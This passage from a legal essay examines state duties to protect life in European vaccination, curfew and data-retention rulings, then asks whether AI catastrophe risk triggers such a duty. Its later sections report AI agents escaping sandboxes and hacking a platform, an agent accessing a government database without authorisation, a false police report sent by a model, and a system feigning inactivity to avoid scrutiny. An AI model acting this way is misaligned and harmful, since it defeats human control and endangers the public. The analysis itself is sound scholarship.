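| Legitimate aim | Article 8 lists health and the rights of others | Protecting life and keeping hospitals working are legitimate purposes |
| Latitude | Health policy, and no European agreement on compulsion | Tentative science and a threat to very important interests |
| Need for the measure | Expert warnings that vaccination rates might fall | No milder measure that was clearly as effective |
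| Fair balance | Small fine, temporary exclusion, exemptions, rare side effects | Great danger, short duration, regional limits, exceptions |

*Vavřička* would almost certainly have been decided the same way without the duty to protect life. The German curfew would probably have survived too, though this is less certain because the measure was severe and its benefit uncertain. The German Constitutional Court called life and health exceptionally significant interests "in their own right", and ranked a functioning healthcare system equally. This suggests that their weight came from their importance rather than from the duty.

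In Alexy's formula, a duty could still matter by increasing the abstract weight of life. Suppose the curfew is a serious restriction (4), the threat to life is also serious (4), and the evidence that the curfew will help is half as reliable as the evidence that it restricts freedom. If freedom and life have equal abstract weight, the result is 4 / (4 × 0.5) = 2, and the curfew fails. If the duty doubled the abstract weight of life, the result would be 1, a stalemate in which parliament may choose.

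But judges could also reach 1 by accepting parliament's forecast as fully reliable, or parliament could reach it by reducing the restriction from serious to moderate (2) through exceptions and a short duration. The German judges relied on parliament's forecast and on the limits built into the law, so they did not need extra weight from a duty.

A duty to protect life rules out doing nothing, but this rarely helps a government, because the necessity test already excludes milder alternatives that protect people less well, and doing nothing usually protects them least. It helps most when opponents argue that the danger is not the state's concern, which is hard to argue about a deadly disease.

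### An observed disease

Evidence as strong as that in both cases would be hard to produce for a catastrophe that has never happened. The Czech government could cite long medical experience with the diseases and an annual count of children seriously harmed by vaccines. The Strasbourg court stressed that the case concerned diseases "well known to medical science". Ważyńska-Finck reads this as a warning against extending the judgment too readily, even to COVID-19.

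COVID-19 was new, but people were already in hospital with it, and the uncertainty in the German case was mainly about how well a curfew would work. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, nobody had presented reliable findings that the danger to life was minimal or non-existent. For an AI catastrophe, experts disagree about the danger itself. A court that accepts a tenable forecast about whether a measure will work can be stricter about whether the danger exists, as the collider judges were.

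The infection rate also gave the curfew a built-in limit. Officials could use it to see each day where the danger was growing, and the restrictions ended automatically when the rate fell. A compute-monitoring law would set its threshold by how much computing a company uses, which is at best an indirect sign of danger. That measure could not show that the danger had passed, so the law would need another way to end or be reviewed.

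The German rule about improving knowledge is easier to apply to AI. A government that restricts people on an uncertain forecast has to keep investigating, and reports from AI companies could supply some of the missing information. If the government learned little from several years of reports, that would count against keeping the law.

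## Identifying users and retaining data: the duty used to justify surveillance

A state's duty to protect people from crime may require it to identify offenders, and governments have used this need to defend surveillance. Two European courts have considered the argument and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had given too much protection to an internet user's anonymity. In 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, accepted that states have duties to victims of crime but held that these duties could not justify storing data about nearly everyone's communications.

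### K.U. v Finland: an advertisement nobody could trace

On 15 March 1999 somebody placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old Finnish boy, claiming that he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy his own age or older. The advertisement included his age, a detailed physical description, a link to a web page with his picture, and his telephone number with one digit wrong. The boy learned of it when a man emailed him and offered to meet.

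The authorities identified that man through his email address but could not identify the person who had placed the advertisement. The service provider refused to name the customer behind the IP address, the number assigned to an internet connection, because Finnish law made this information confidential. Police could obtain it when investigating certain offences, but not for malicious misrepresentation, which carried at most four months in prison. A Helsinki court therefore refused to order disclosure, and the appeal court agreed.

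The boy complained that the law protected the criminal and left the victim without a remedy. Finland replied that its law was meant to protect free expression and anonymous speech. It added that placing the advertisement was already a crime, which deterred people, and that the boy could claim damages from the company running the server.

In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It held that making an act a crime deters few people if nobody can identify the offender. Damages from the company were not enough, because the victim needed a way to bring the offender to justice. The court also held that Finland could not plead ignorance, because by 1999 it was well known that criminals could exploit the internet's anonymity. It concluded that the confidentiality of communications "cannot be absolute and must yield on occasion" to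 aims such as preventing crime and protecting other people's rights (para. 49).

In paragraph 48, the Court repeated the two limits from *Osman*, on the burden the duty may place on the state and on respect for other rights, and noted that offenders can also rely on privacy and free expression. It left parliament to reconcile the competing rights. Finland already had a law, in force since 2004, that let a judge order disclosure when there were reasonable grounds to believe that publishing a message was a crime. The Court awarded the boy €3,000.

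The dispute was only about disclosure. The provider refused to name its customer but did not say that its records were missing, so the judges did not consider whether a state must make companies keep records in case the police need them later.

### La Quadrature du Net: from disclosure to retention

Governments argued that if a state has to be able to identify offenders, it also has to make sure that the evidence exists. The Court of Justice considered this argument in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a group of French and Belgian cases named after a French digital rights organisation. French and Belgian law required telephone and internet companies to keep their users' traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

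An EU directive on electronic privacy makes communications data confidential. States may make exceptions for purposes such as fighting crime, but only through proportionate measures that respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether a state could require general retention of this data to fulfil its positive obligations to children, by making it possible to identify and punish people who abuse them. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, asked whether the right to security in Article 6 of the Charter could justify retention.

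The right to security had already attracted attention in 2014, when the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that required data retention but mentioned this right in its reasoning. HIIG's *ECJ and data retention emergence of a right to security*, from a Berlin research institute, wondered whether the judges had laid the foundation for positive obligations. In paragraphs 123 to 125 of the 2020 judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that out for Article 6. It reasoned as follows:

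1. Article 6 of the Charter corresponds to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees "liberty and security of person".
2. The Strasbourg court reads Article 5 as protection against arbitrary detention.
3. The danger it guards against is therefore an act of the authorities themselves.
4. So Article 6 does not oblige the authorities to take specific measures to prevent or punish crimes.

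This reading does not give everyone a right to be kept safe from crime in general. If it did, a government could describe almost any police power as required by human rights.

The judges did accept that other parts of the Charter can impose positive obligations. Under paragraph 126, the state may have to adopt legal measures to protect private life (Article 7), physical and mental integrity (Article 3) and freedom from inhuman treatment (Article 4), particularly for children and other vulnerable people. In paragraphs 127 and 128, the judges said they had to strike a balance with these obligations in mind. They described the obligations in terms very close to *K.U.*, including the need for effective investigations and the limits that protect suspects.

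The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore gave weight to the duty to protect, but found it insufficient. It held in paragraph 145 that "even" these positive obligations cannot justify so serious an interference with the rights of practically the entire population when their data reveal not even an indirect link to the crimes the state wants to fight. The court repeated the passage in a later Irish case (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). Only national security can justify keeping everyone's traffic and location data, and only for a limited time and in the face of a serious threat that is present or foreseeable.

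The Court considered the interference serious because traffic and location data, taken together, can reveal where people live and travel, whom they know, and even their health, beliefs or sexual orientation. It regards such a profile as no less sensitive than the content of messages. Storing the data is an interference even if nobody looks at it, partly because people may speak less freely if they know that companies are keeping records for the police.

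None of the obligations listed in paragraph 145 comes from Article 2 of the Charter, which protects the right to life, so a government could argue that a duty to save lives carries more weight than the duties the judges rejected. But the lack of a link between most people's data and any crime would be just as much of a problem, and the Irish case, which arose from a murder, gives little reason to expect a different result.

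### What separates the two rulings

In *K.U.*, somebody had already committed an offence against one victim, and the police wanted the name of one subscriber whose connection was directly tied to it. The French and Belgian laws applied to people whom nobody suspected, before any crime had happened. A judge asked to order disclosure can look at the message and decide whether the suspicion is reasonable, but no judge can do this for each person when a law covers everyone.

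The type of data also differed. A subscriber's name says little about that person's life, whereas months of call and location records can say a great deal. Robinson (2025), in *A ‘necessary and limited development’ of the data retention case law*, describes the resulting scheme, in which more intrusive data require a more important purpose:

| Data | What EU law lets a state require companies to keep |
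|---|---|
| Content of communications | Nothing in advance, for any purpose |
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's only for national security; data on selected groups or places to fight serious crime |
| IP addresses of the people sending communications | Everyone's, for a limited time, to fight serious crime |
| Customers' identities | Everyone's, to fight any crime |

Cases like the Finnish boy's did much to shape the rule on IP addresses. In 2020 the Court of Justice recognised that an IP address may be the only clue to who committed an offence online, especially when people acquire or share images of child sexual abuse. It therefore allowed a form of general retention for the sake of victims, although it also considered this a serious interference.

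But the two courts' rules could conflict. The Finnish offence carried a maximum of four months in prison, so a state might not have classified it as serious crime, yet Strasbourg still required the authorities to be able to identify the offender. If the provider had kept the address only because the law made it, EU law as it stood in 2020 might have prevented the police from using it. A state could have avoided the conflict by treating sexual offences against children as serious whatever the maximum sentence.

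### Garda Síochána: a murder investigation

The Irish case tested whether the ban on general retention held for a crime as serious as murder. In March 2015 a man known in the proceedings as G.D. received a life sentence for the murder of a person who had disappeared in August 2012 and whose remains were found more than a year later. The trial court had admitted as evidence telephone data that the police obtained under an Irish retention law of 2011, and G.D. challenged that law.

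Ireland's Supreme Court doubted that anything short of general data retention would work. Police rarely know in advance who will commit a serious crime or where, so they cannot choose whose data to keep. An order to freeze existing data helps only if they identify a suspect early. The court asked whether it would have to declare the law incompatible even if it found, on all the evidence, that retention was essential and strictly necessary for fighting serious crime.

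On 5 April 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law ruled out general retention of data to fight crime. Under paragraph 93 of the judgment, retention must also strike a fair balance, so a government can lose even if no milder measure would work as well. A duty to fight crime effectively is therefore not enough to justify retention.

The judges also thought that Ireland had underestimated the alternatives. States may:

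- require shops to check and record the identity of anyone buying a prepaid SIM card;
- keep data on people with convictions for serious crimes and a high risk of reoffending;
- keep data from areas with high crime rates, or from places such as airports, stations and tollbooths, without any specific sign that a crime is being prepared there; and
- order a "quick freeze" of data that companies still hold, including data about a victim's contacts or the place where someone disappeared.

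A quick freeze is possible from the first stage of an investigation and does not require a suspect. But companies normally delete or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need them for purposes such as billing. If a disappearance does not look like a crime at first, and the remains are found a year later, there may be no data left to freeze. The ruling therefore means that some serious crimes will be harder to solve. The Court answers in paragraph 69 that investigations depend on many methods, which is true in general but would not console a family whose case depended on the missing data.

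The permission to target places could also become very broad, because a state that listed enough high-crime districts, stations and motorways might cover most of its population. Robinson notes that only a handful of EU countries have passed or proposed targeted schemes, and that it is disputed how far these schemes make data retention the rule again rather than the exception.

### SpaceNet: shorter storage and better safeguards

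Germany tried to make general retention acceptable by limiting it. Its law required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks, much shorter periods than those in earlier cases. It excluded email, the content of messages and the websites people visited, and it restricted access to the stored data. According to *CJEU*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim, the law had been on hold since 2017.

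In *SpaceNet*, decided on 20 September 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union found these limits insufficient. Ten weeks of call records and four weeks of locations can still reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. The law exempted only about 1,300 social or religious organisations and authorities, so companies also had to keep the data of doctors, lawyers and journalists. Strict rules on access could not make the retention lawful, because storing data and consulting them are separate interferences that each need their own justification.

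The European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The judges rejected this, saying that a threat to national security has to arise from sufficiently concrete circumstances, whereas the risk of serious crime is general and permanent. If that risk were enough to justify general data retention, the retention would never have to end. In paragraph 124 the judges repeated that positive obligations could not justify general retention either.

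The Court should perhaps have given more weight to the shorter storage periods. Ten weeks of data reveal less than a year's, and a test of how serious an interference is ought to reflect that difference. The Court treated both as serious, so it did not need to compare them. This makes the rule clear, but it gives governments less reason to shorten storage periods, because a shorter period alone will not save a law that covers everyone.

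### Finding copyright infringers

The Court of Justice was more accommodating on 30 April 2024, in a case about a much less serious problem, the illegal sharing of films and music. The French agency Hadopi, since merged into the media regulator ARCOM, pursued the file-sharers. Organisations representing copyright holders collected the IP addresses of suspects, and the agency obtained the matching names from internet providers. Robinson describes a "three strikes" system, in which two warnings come before a possible referral to prosecutors. Gross negligence, the lesser of the two offences, carries a fine of at most €3,000.

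Under the 2020 ruling, states could require general retention of IP addresses only to fight serious crime or protect national security, and copyright infringement usually does not qualify. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, proposed an adjustment. He argued that denying the agency access would mean accepting "general impunity for offences committed exclusively online", according to a press release reproduced by IEU Monitoring. His argument resembles the reasoning in *K.U.*, though this case concerned films and music rather than a child's safety.

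In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the judges allowed the identification of suspected infringers on these conditions:

- providers must keep identities, IP addresses and other traffic data in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a profile, and no longer than strictly necessary;
- the agency may use the data only to identify suspects and take action against them, and its officials may not follow what those people do online;
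- if a person keeps infringing, a court or independent body must give approval before officials link the name to the titles of the works, and a machine may not take that decision alone; and
- an independent body must regularly check the agency's data system for abuse and reliability.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, from the Greek copyright authority OPI, explains that the Court now considers that general retention of IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference. If technical barriers prevent anyone from using the addresses to build a profile, the interference is lighter, and a less important purpose can justify it. The ruling largely removes the conflict with *K.U.*, because a state may now store IP addresses under these conditions to identify people who commit minor offences.

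The applicants were dismayed by the ruling. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) accuses the ECJ of ending online anonymity by giving police broad access to the identities behind IP addresses. It also expected independent approval to amount to outsiders clicking a button. This second criticism has some force, because eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* reports that the French court itself thought prior review nearly impracticable, given how many identities the agency collects each year. The ECJ reduced the number of reviews by requiring them only for repeat infringers, but a reviewer with many similar files may still approve them routinely.

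The rulings suggest that a duty to protect is not the deciding factor. A state may identify file-sharers to protect copyright, but it may not store everyone's call and location data to solve murders. The duty to the victim is far stronger in a murder case, but storing everyone's data is also a far more serious interference. A government can gain more by separating the data than by invoking a stronger duty, and it could do the same with records of computing use.

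### Big Brother Watch: safeguards for secret surveillance

The Strasbourg court has been more willing to accept mass surveillance, provided that it has strict safeguards. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how American and British agencies collected and shared communications. Civil liberties organisations then complained about the British programmes. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the organisations believed the agencies had probably intercepted some of their communications.

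In bulk interception, an agency taps cables that carry international traffic and searches it with "selectors", such as an email address. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber did not forbid this, and held that states have a wide margin of appreciation to decide whether they need bulk interception for national security, but a narrower one in how they operate it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, by contrast, states had a narrow margin on the aim and a wide one on the means. The difference makes sense, because the means of surveillance are what intrude on privacy.

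The intrusion grows as the process moves from collecting data to searching them, reading the results and passing them on. The Court therefore requires "end-to-end safeguards", which apply at every stage. An independent body has to authorise the operation at the outset. National law must also set out clearly:

- the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which it may affect an individual;
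- how the agency obtains authorisation, and how it selects, examines and uses material;
- the precautions for sharing material with others;
- how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must delete material; and
- how independent bodies supervise the system and review its use afterwards.

Neerhut and Hutson point out in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law* that the Grand Chamber added independent supervision and independent review to an earlier list of six safeguards.

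The British system had three fundamental defects. No independent body authorised the warrants, the applications for them did not state the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8, as CR-online's *EHCR, Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* reports. The system also violated journalists' freedom of expression by giving their confidential material too little protection. Voorhoof (2021), in *Case Law Strasbourg Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, notes that Britain had by then updated its rules in a 2016 act.

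Several governments relied on this judgment in *SpaceNet* to argue that human rights law permits general data retention. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in paragraph 125 that the judgment concerned international communications, not the retention of data on a country's own territory. It added that the Convention sets a minimum, which EU law may exceed. An EU government that meets the Strasbourg court's safeguards may therefore still lose before the Court of Justice.

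### Do protective duties become a licence for coercion?

Some human rights scholars think courts made a mistake long before governments began citing positive obligations to defend data retention. Liora Lazarus, Natasa Mavronicola and Laurens Lavrysen have examined what happens when human rights, which traditionally restrained the police and the criminal law, are used to require more of both. Lazarus asked in the title of a 2012 essay whether the resulting obligations are duties to protect or to coerce. In *Coercive Human Rights* (2020), which she edited with Lavrysen, Mavronicola warns that states may use more coercion than protection requires (overreach), courts may weaken the rights that restrain coercion (dilution), and everyone may neglect non-punitive ways of keeping people safe (diversion).

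In *K.U.*, the judges told states to criminalise offences against the person and to back this up with effective investigation and prosecution. Officials can then present a new surveillance law as a human rights measure, which makes its critics appear to be arguing against victims. The Belgian question in *La Quadrature du Net* followed this pattern, using a duty to abused children as a reason for storing the data of people who had harmed nobody. Governments also have more incentive to expand their powers than to limit them, because a court may condemn them after a terrible crime for having had too few powers, while the harm from excessive powers is spread thinly over millions of people.

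The reply is that victims have rights too, and that a state that does nothing is not neutral between them and their attackers. The Finnish boy could not find out who had exposed him to approaches from adults, and only the state could compel the company to identify that person. His claim also rested on privacy, which protects anonymous speakers too. If human rights only limited what the state could do, the law would have protected the privacy of the person who placed the advertisement and ignored the boy's. The power he needed was modest, since a judge could order the company to disclose one name on reasonable suspicion of a crime.

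This reply justifies the result in *K.U.*, but governments have tried to use it to justify much more than it supports. Stoyanova's objection to *Vavřička* does not apply to *K.U.*, because the judges could specify which boy the state had to protect and what it owed him, a legal power to identify whoever had placed the advertisement. Supporters of general retention could point to real victims of crime but could not show that the state owed those victims a record of everybody else's telephone calls.

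## Would the risk of an AI catastrophe trigger a duty to protect?

The boy in *K.U.* was a known victim, but nobody can identify the future victims of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether the worst kind could happen. No court appears to have decided whether this danger obliges a state to act, and legal scholars have written little about it. Sancin (2024), in an introduction to a group of articles in *Agora* on AI and the right to life, found no in-depth research on how the two interact.

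Three law professors in Hong Kong have since made the fullest argument that states do have such a duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reason as follows:

1. Many AI experts warn that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others doubt it, and nobody can calculate the probability.
2. The precautionary principle covers dangers of this kind, which are serious but uncertain.
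3. This principle began in environmental law but is now a general principle of international law, which also covers public health and dangerous technologies.
4. Courts and UN bodies have read precaution into the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials.
5. States must therefore regulate AI's extinction risk now, without waiting for proof.

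They leave the details of regulation to others, but expect rules on licensing, operation and supervision like those *Öneryıldız* requires. The part of the argument about private companies is well established. The argument is much weaker on the status of precaution and on the final step, from a principle about uncertainty to an obligation to regulate.

### Is precaution a general principle of law?

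Many environmental treaties contain the precautionary principle, and the EU's General Court treats it as a general principle of EU law that also applies to health and consumer protection. International courts have been more hesitant. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. In 2024 the tribunal held that states must apply the principle to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but that ruling also concerned the environment.

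Druzin and colleagues cite authorities that go against their position. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar who supports a strong duty of precaution, argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice used precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and did not settle the matter.

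The authorities therefore do not fully support the third step, but the argument can hold without it. Human rights treaties already require states to protect life, and precaution is needed only to decide how much evidence should trigger that duty. A human rights court can use precaution for this purpose without ruling on its status in general international law, as the Strasbourg court did in *Tătar*.

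### From permission to obligation

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. It rules out a lack of full certainty as an excuse for delay but does not specify how much evidence obliges a state to act. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge at the International Court of Justice, thought the principle could create an obligation to act. The law of the sea tribunal came close to this view in 2011, when it held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The international lawyer James Crawford described a weaker reading, under which uncertainty justifies regulation without requiring it.

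Many of the cases that Druzin and colleagues cite support only the weaker reading. In a dispute over a ban on asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The EU's Court of Justice has held that authorities may protect health before the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent. In both situations, public authorities were defending restrictions they had chosen to impose. Such rulings are of little use to a citizen who sues for regulation, but they could help a government defend a law on monitoring AI.

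The human rights sources come closer to establishing an obligation. General Comment 36, adopted in 2018, interprets the right to life for the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under paragraph 21, states must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats" from private persons and companies, even if those threats are not imminent. Under paragraph 7, a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Paragraph 62 endorses a precautionary approach, but only for environmental harm. General comments are authoritative interpretations, but they do not bind states.

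The Committee's decisions are more cautious than this wording. The Hong Kong professors point out that in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, the Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It upheld the complaint under other rights.

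The professors also cite *Öneryıldız* and a Russian reservoir case for a duty to deal with dangers that had "yet to materialize". By the time of the judgments, methane had exploded in the first case and the reservoir had flooded people's homes in the second. The rulings show that a state must act before a known danger causes harm, but they give much less support to a duty to act where scientists dispute the danger itself.

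Druzin and colleagues would go further and make AI developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice refused to read it into a river treaty in 2010. But they rightly argue that the company creating a danger often has most of the information about it. That is a strong argument for making the company share the information, even if a court would not make it prove safety. A rule that applied only when a system is sold would also miss AI systems that cause harm while their developer is still testing them.

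### What the critics say

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, McGinnis (2022) argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable. McGinnis also argues that rules in one country might give rogue states an advantage, and that an international ban would fail because nobody can verify what researchers in another country are doing. The paper instead proposes subsidising AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build knowledge of the dangers.

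The point about identifying dangerous research is strong, because courts fault a state only for omitting measures it could reasonably have taken, and officials cannot stop dangerous research they cannot recognize. But their inability to recognize it is also a reason to gather information. The subsidies would be a protective measure too, so a state that chose them could argue that it was already meeting its duty.

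Competition between countries makes AI different from climate change. A state that cuts its emissions reduces the total harm a little, which is why the "drop in the ocean" argument failed in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. But if a state slows its own AI developers, less careful ones elsewhere may take the lead, and the risk may not fall at all. This objection is much weaker against measures that hardly slow anyone down, such as reporting accidents.

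Others deny that the danger is worth discussing. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, dismisses claims that AI threatens humanity's existence as "nonsense with no basis in fact". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* treats extinction by a rogue AI as hypothetical, but accepts that people could use AI to cause massive numbers of deaths. A court would have to consider these two dangers separately, because the evidence for misuse by people is much better.

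Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers sceptics who would ignore any risk that nobody can quantify. When a technology creates a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, Tokson favours a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This strategy would have required shutting down the Large Hadron Collider if it also covered trivial risks. Because it is limited to nontrivial ones, someone still has to show that the risk is more than trivial, which the sceptics dispute.

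Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the largest survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues in 2024, the share was slightly lower, between 38% and 51% depending on the wording of the question. These estimates are guesses, but so many specialists share the concern that a court could not treat it as one person's invention.

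### What governments know

A state's duty to protect life depends on what it knew or ought to have known. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. The declaration contained no binding commitments, but its signatories cannot plausibly claim that they did not know of the danger.

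Governments have since organised more systematic advice. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February. It found that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way but were improving in the relevant abilities. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. In 2025, the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year.

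Governments received more direct evidence in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke out of environments meant to isolate them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four non-profit organisations, alleges that OpenAI discovered the attack only days later. It also cites reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of similar events. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and in another, an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Public authorities therefore have first-hand experience of AI systems acting without human direction. According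 to the Los Angeles Times, California alleges in its own suit that the July attack was foreseeable. A European government that alleged this could hardly say afterwards that it had no reason to expect another attack.

METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2026, can support either side. METR's best guess was that in July there had been a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A government could cite METR to show that no catastrophe was imminent. A complainant could answer that limited abilities protect people only temporarily, because developers are working to make models more capable.

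British politicians have discussed the risk. Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, describes quoting warnings of existential risk from Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton while chairing the inquiry. Yet the committee's final report identified equality, privacy and the right to a remedy as the three fundamental principles, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of parliament asked for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the government thought this the wrong approach. Refusing a ban does not breach a duty to protect life, because states may choose how to fulfil that duty, but the exchange would make it hard for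 the government to claim that it did not know about the risk.

This shows that governments know AI systems can escape containment, but they know only that many experts fear extinction and many others do not. Each of the earlier tests has to be applied with that difference in mind.

### Osman: a specific and immediate threat

The risk of extinction does not meet the *Osman* threshold on present evidence. No one can point to a particular system that is about to kill people, and METR considered the risk low. The Court relaxed the timing requirement in *Kurt*, but that case concerned a man who had already been violent and was threatening particular people.

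The July attack does not change this. Nobody died, and the agents broke into a software platform. In *Osman*, the Strasbourg judges reasoned similarly about the broken windows and slashed tyres, which were alarming but had not threatened anyone's life. A complainant could rely instead on *Kotilainen*, where the police owed special diligence because there were concrete doubts about a gun owner, even though a killing was not foreseeable. After July, officials have concrete doubts about how well one company contains its systems. But a gun is made to kill, whereas an AI agent is a general tool. The Finnish police also already had the power to take the gun, and many governments have no comparable power to seize or stop an AI agent.

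A smaller catastrophe could easily meet the threshold. Suppose a developer warned a national cybersecurity agency that escaped agents had gained control of the pumps at a city's waterworks. The residents would be a target population, like the schoolchildren in *Tagayeva*, and the agency would have specific information about the attack. It would have to use its existing powers, for example to disconnect the pumps and warn residents. The duty would apply even if no human was directing the agents, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to natural disasters, as Druzin and colleagues point out.

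### Öneryıldız: a dangerous activity

The regulatory duty is more promising because it covers any activity that may put lives at stake and does not depend on a warning about a particular attack. A complainant would first have to show that developing or running advanced AI is such an activity.

A duty to protect is fairly easy to establish for AI attacks on infrastructure. People understand how the harm would happen, because hospitals, power grids and water supplies depend on computers that AI agents can attack. A London hospital trust acknowledged in 2025 that a cyberattack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. A state that knows AI can carry out such attacks needs rules for the systems capable of them, or at least for the security of the services they might hit. Because the state may choose between these, the duty alone would not require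 it to regulate AI developers.

Nobody has given an account of how AI would cause human extinction that is comparable to the experts' report on methane at Ümraniye, which explained what would ignite and who lived within reach. In *Öneryıldız* the judges inferred Turkey's knowledge of the danger partly from regulations that dealt with the gas. EU law now provides weaker evidence of the same kind for AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the EU's 2025 code of practice for these developers lists loss of human control as one such risk. European governments therefore cannot easily call the danger imaginary.

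The same law would also be their main defence, because it shows that they have acted. Druzin and colleagues object that the AI Act does not directly address extinction, but a law can reduce that risk without mentioning it. A complainant would do better to challenge how officials enforce the rules, since Turkey's failure was also mainly one of enforcement.

### The collider decision: a danger that experts dispute

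Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They place human extinction caused by AI in the last category. The complaint about the Large Hadron Collider also concerned a risk of this kind, and it failed. But the German judges said that a better complaint would need to describe a chain of events that other people can follow and that does not contradict established knowledge.

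Tokson describes such a chain, in which researchers build an AI more capable than people, its aims turn out to conflict with human interests, and it displaces or kills people. For the first step, Tokson points to tasks at which AI already outperforms people. For the second, Tokson's evidence includes existing systems that misbehave, such as one that learned to appear inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. For the last, Tokson relies on species that humans or invasive animals have driven extinct, which is only a loose analogy.

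Tokson would estimate the total risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If each of three steps had a 10% to 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total risk would be between 0.1% and 12.5%. That range is too wide to help a regulator weigh costs against benefits. But the German test is whether reasonable people can follow the reasoning, which does not require a number. Here they can follow it, even if many reject the conclusion.

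The best evidence that the collider was safe was that cosmic rays had long caused similar collisions in nature without disaster. There is no comparable evidence for AI, because machines more capable than people have never existed in nature. METR's reassurance concerned the abilities of existing models, so it will lose its value as models become more capable.

A German court that applied the collider decision consistently would therefore probably not dismiss the risk of extinction as residual risk. The state would at least have to make every effort to recognise the danger early. If judges accepted that experts can explain step by step how AI could cause extinction, and cannot fully exclude it, the state would also have to take suitable precautions. But this conclusion rests on the chamber's remarks about apocalyptic harm, which carry limited authority.

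Even if the state had a duty to take precautions, the complainant would still struggle to win, because the German test for a breach is lenient toward the state and Germany can point to the AI Act. The danger of a smaller catastrophe would be easier to prove, but the same test would apply.

### KlimaSeniorinnen: science and promises

Under *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a threat to life must be serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and somewhat close in time. AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure fit this description reasonably well, because people are already using AI for cyberattacks. The only requirement extinction clearly meets is seriousness, since nobody knows whether or when it might happen.

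The Court gave climate protection considerable weight for reasons that apply only partly to AI:

| Reason in the climate case | AI-enabled attack on infrastructure | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence of the effects on people's rights | Strong for the method of attack, limited for deaths | Experts disagree |
| Severe and possibly irreversible harm | Severe, usually reversible except for deaths | As severe as possible, and irreversible |
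| Effects that cross borders | Yes | Yes |
| General recognition of the problem | Yes | Partial |
| States had promised to act and done too little | General promises on safety | General promises on safety |

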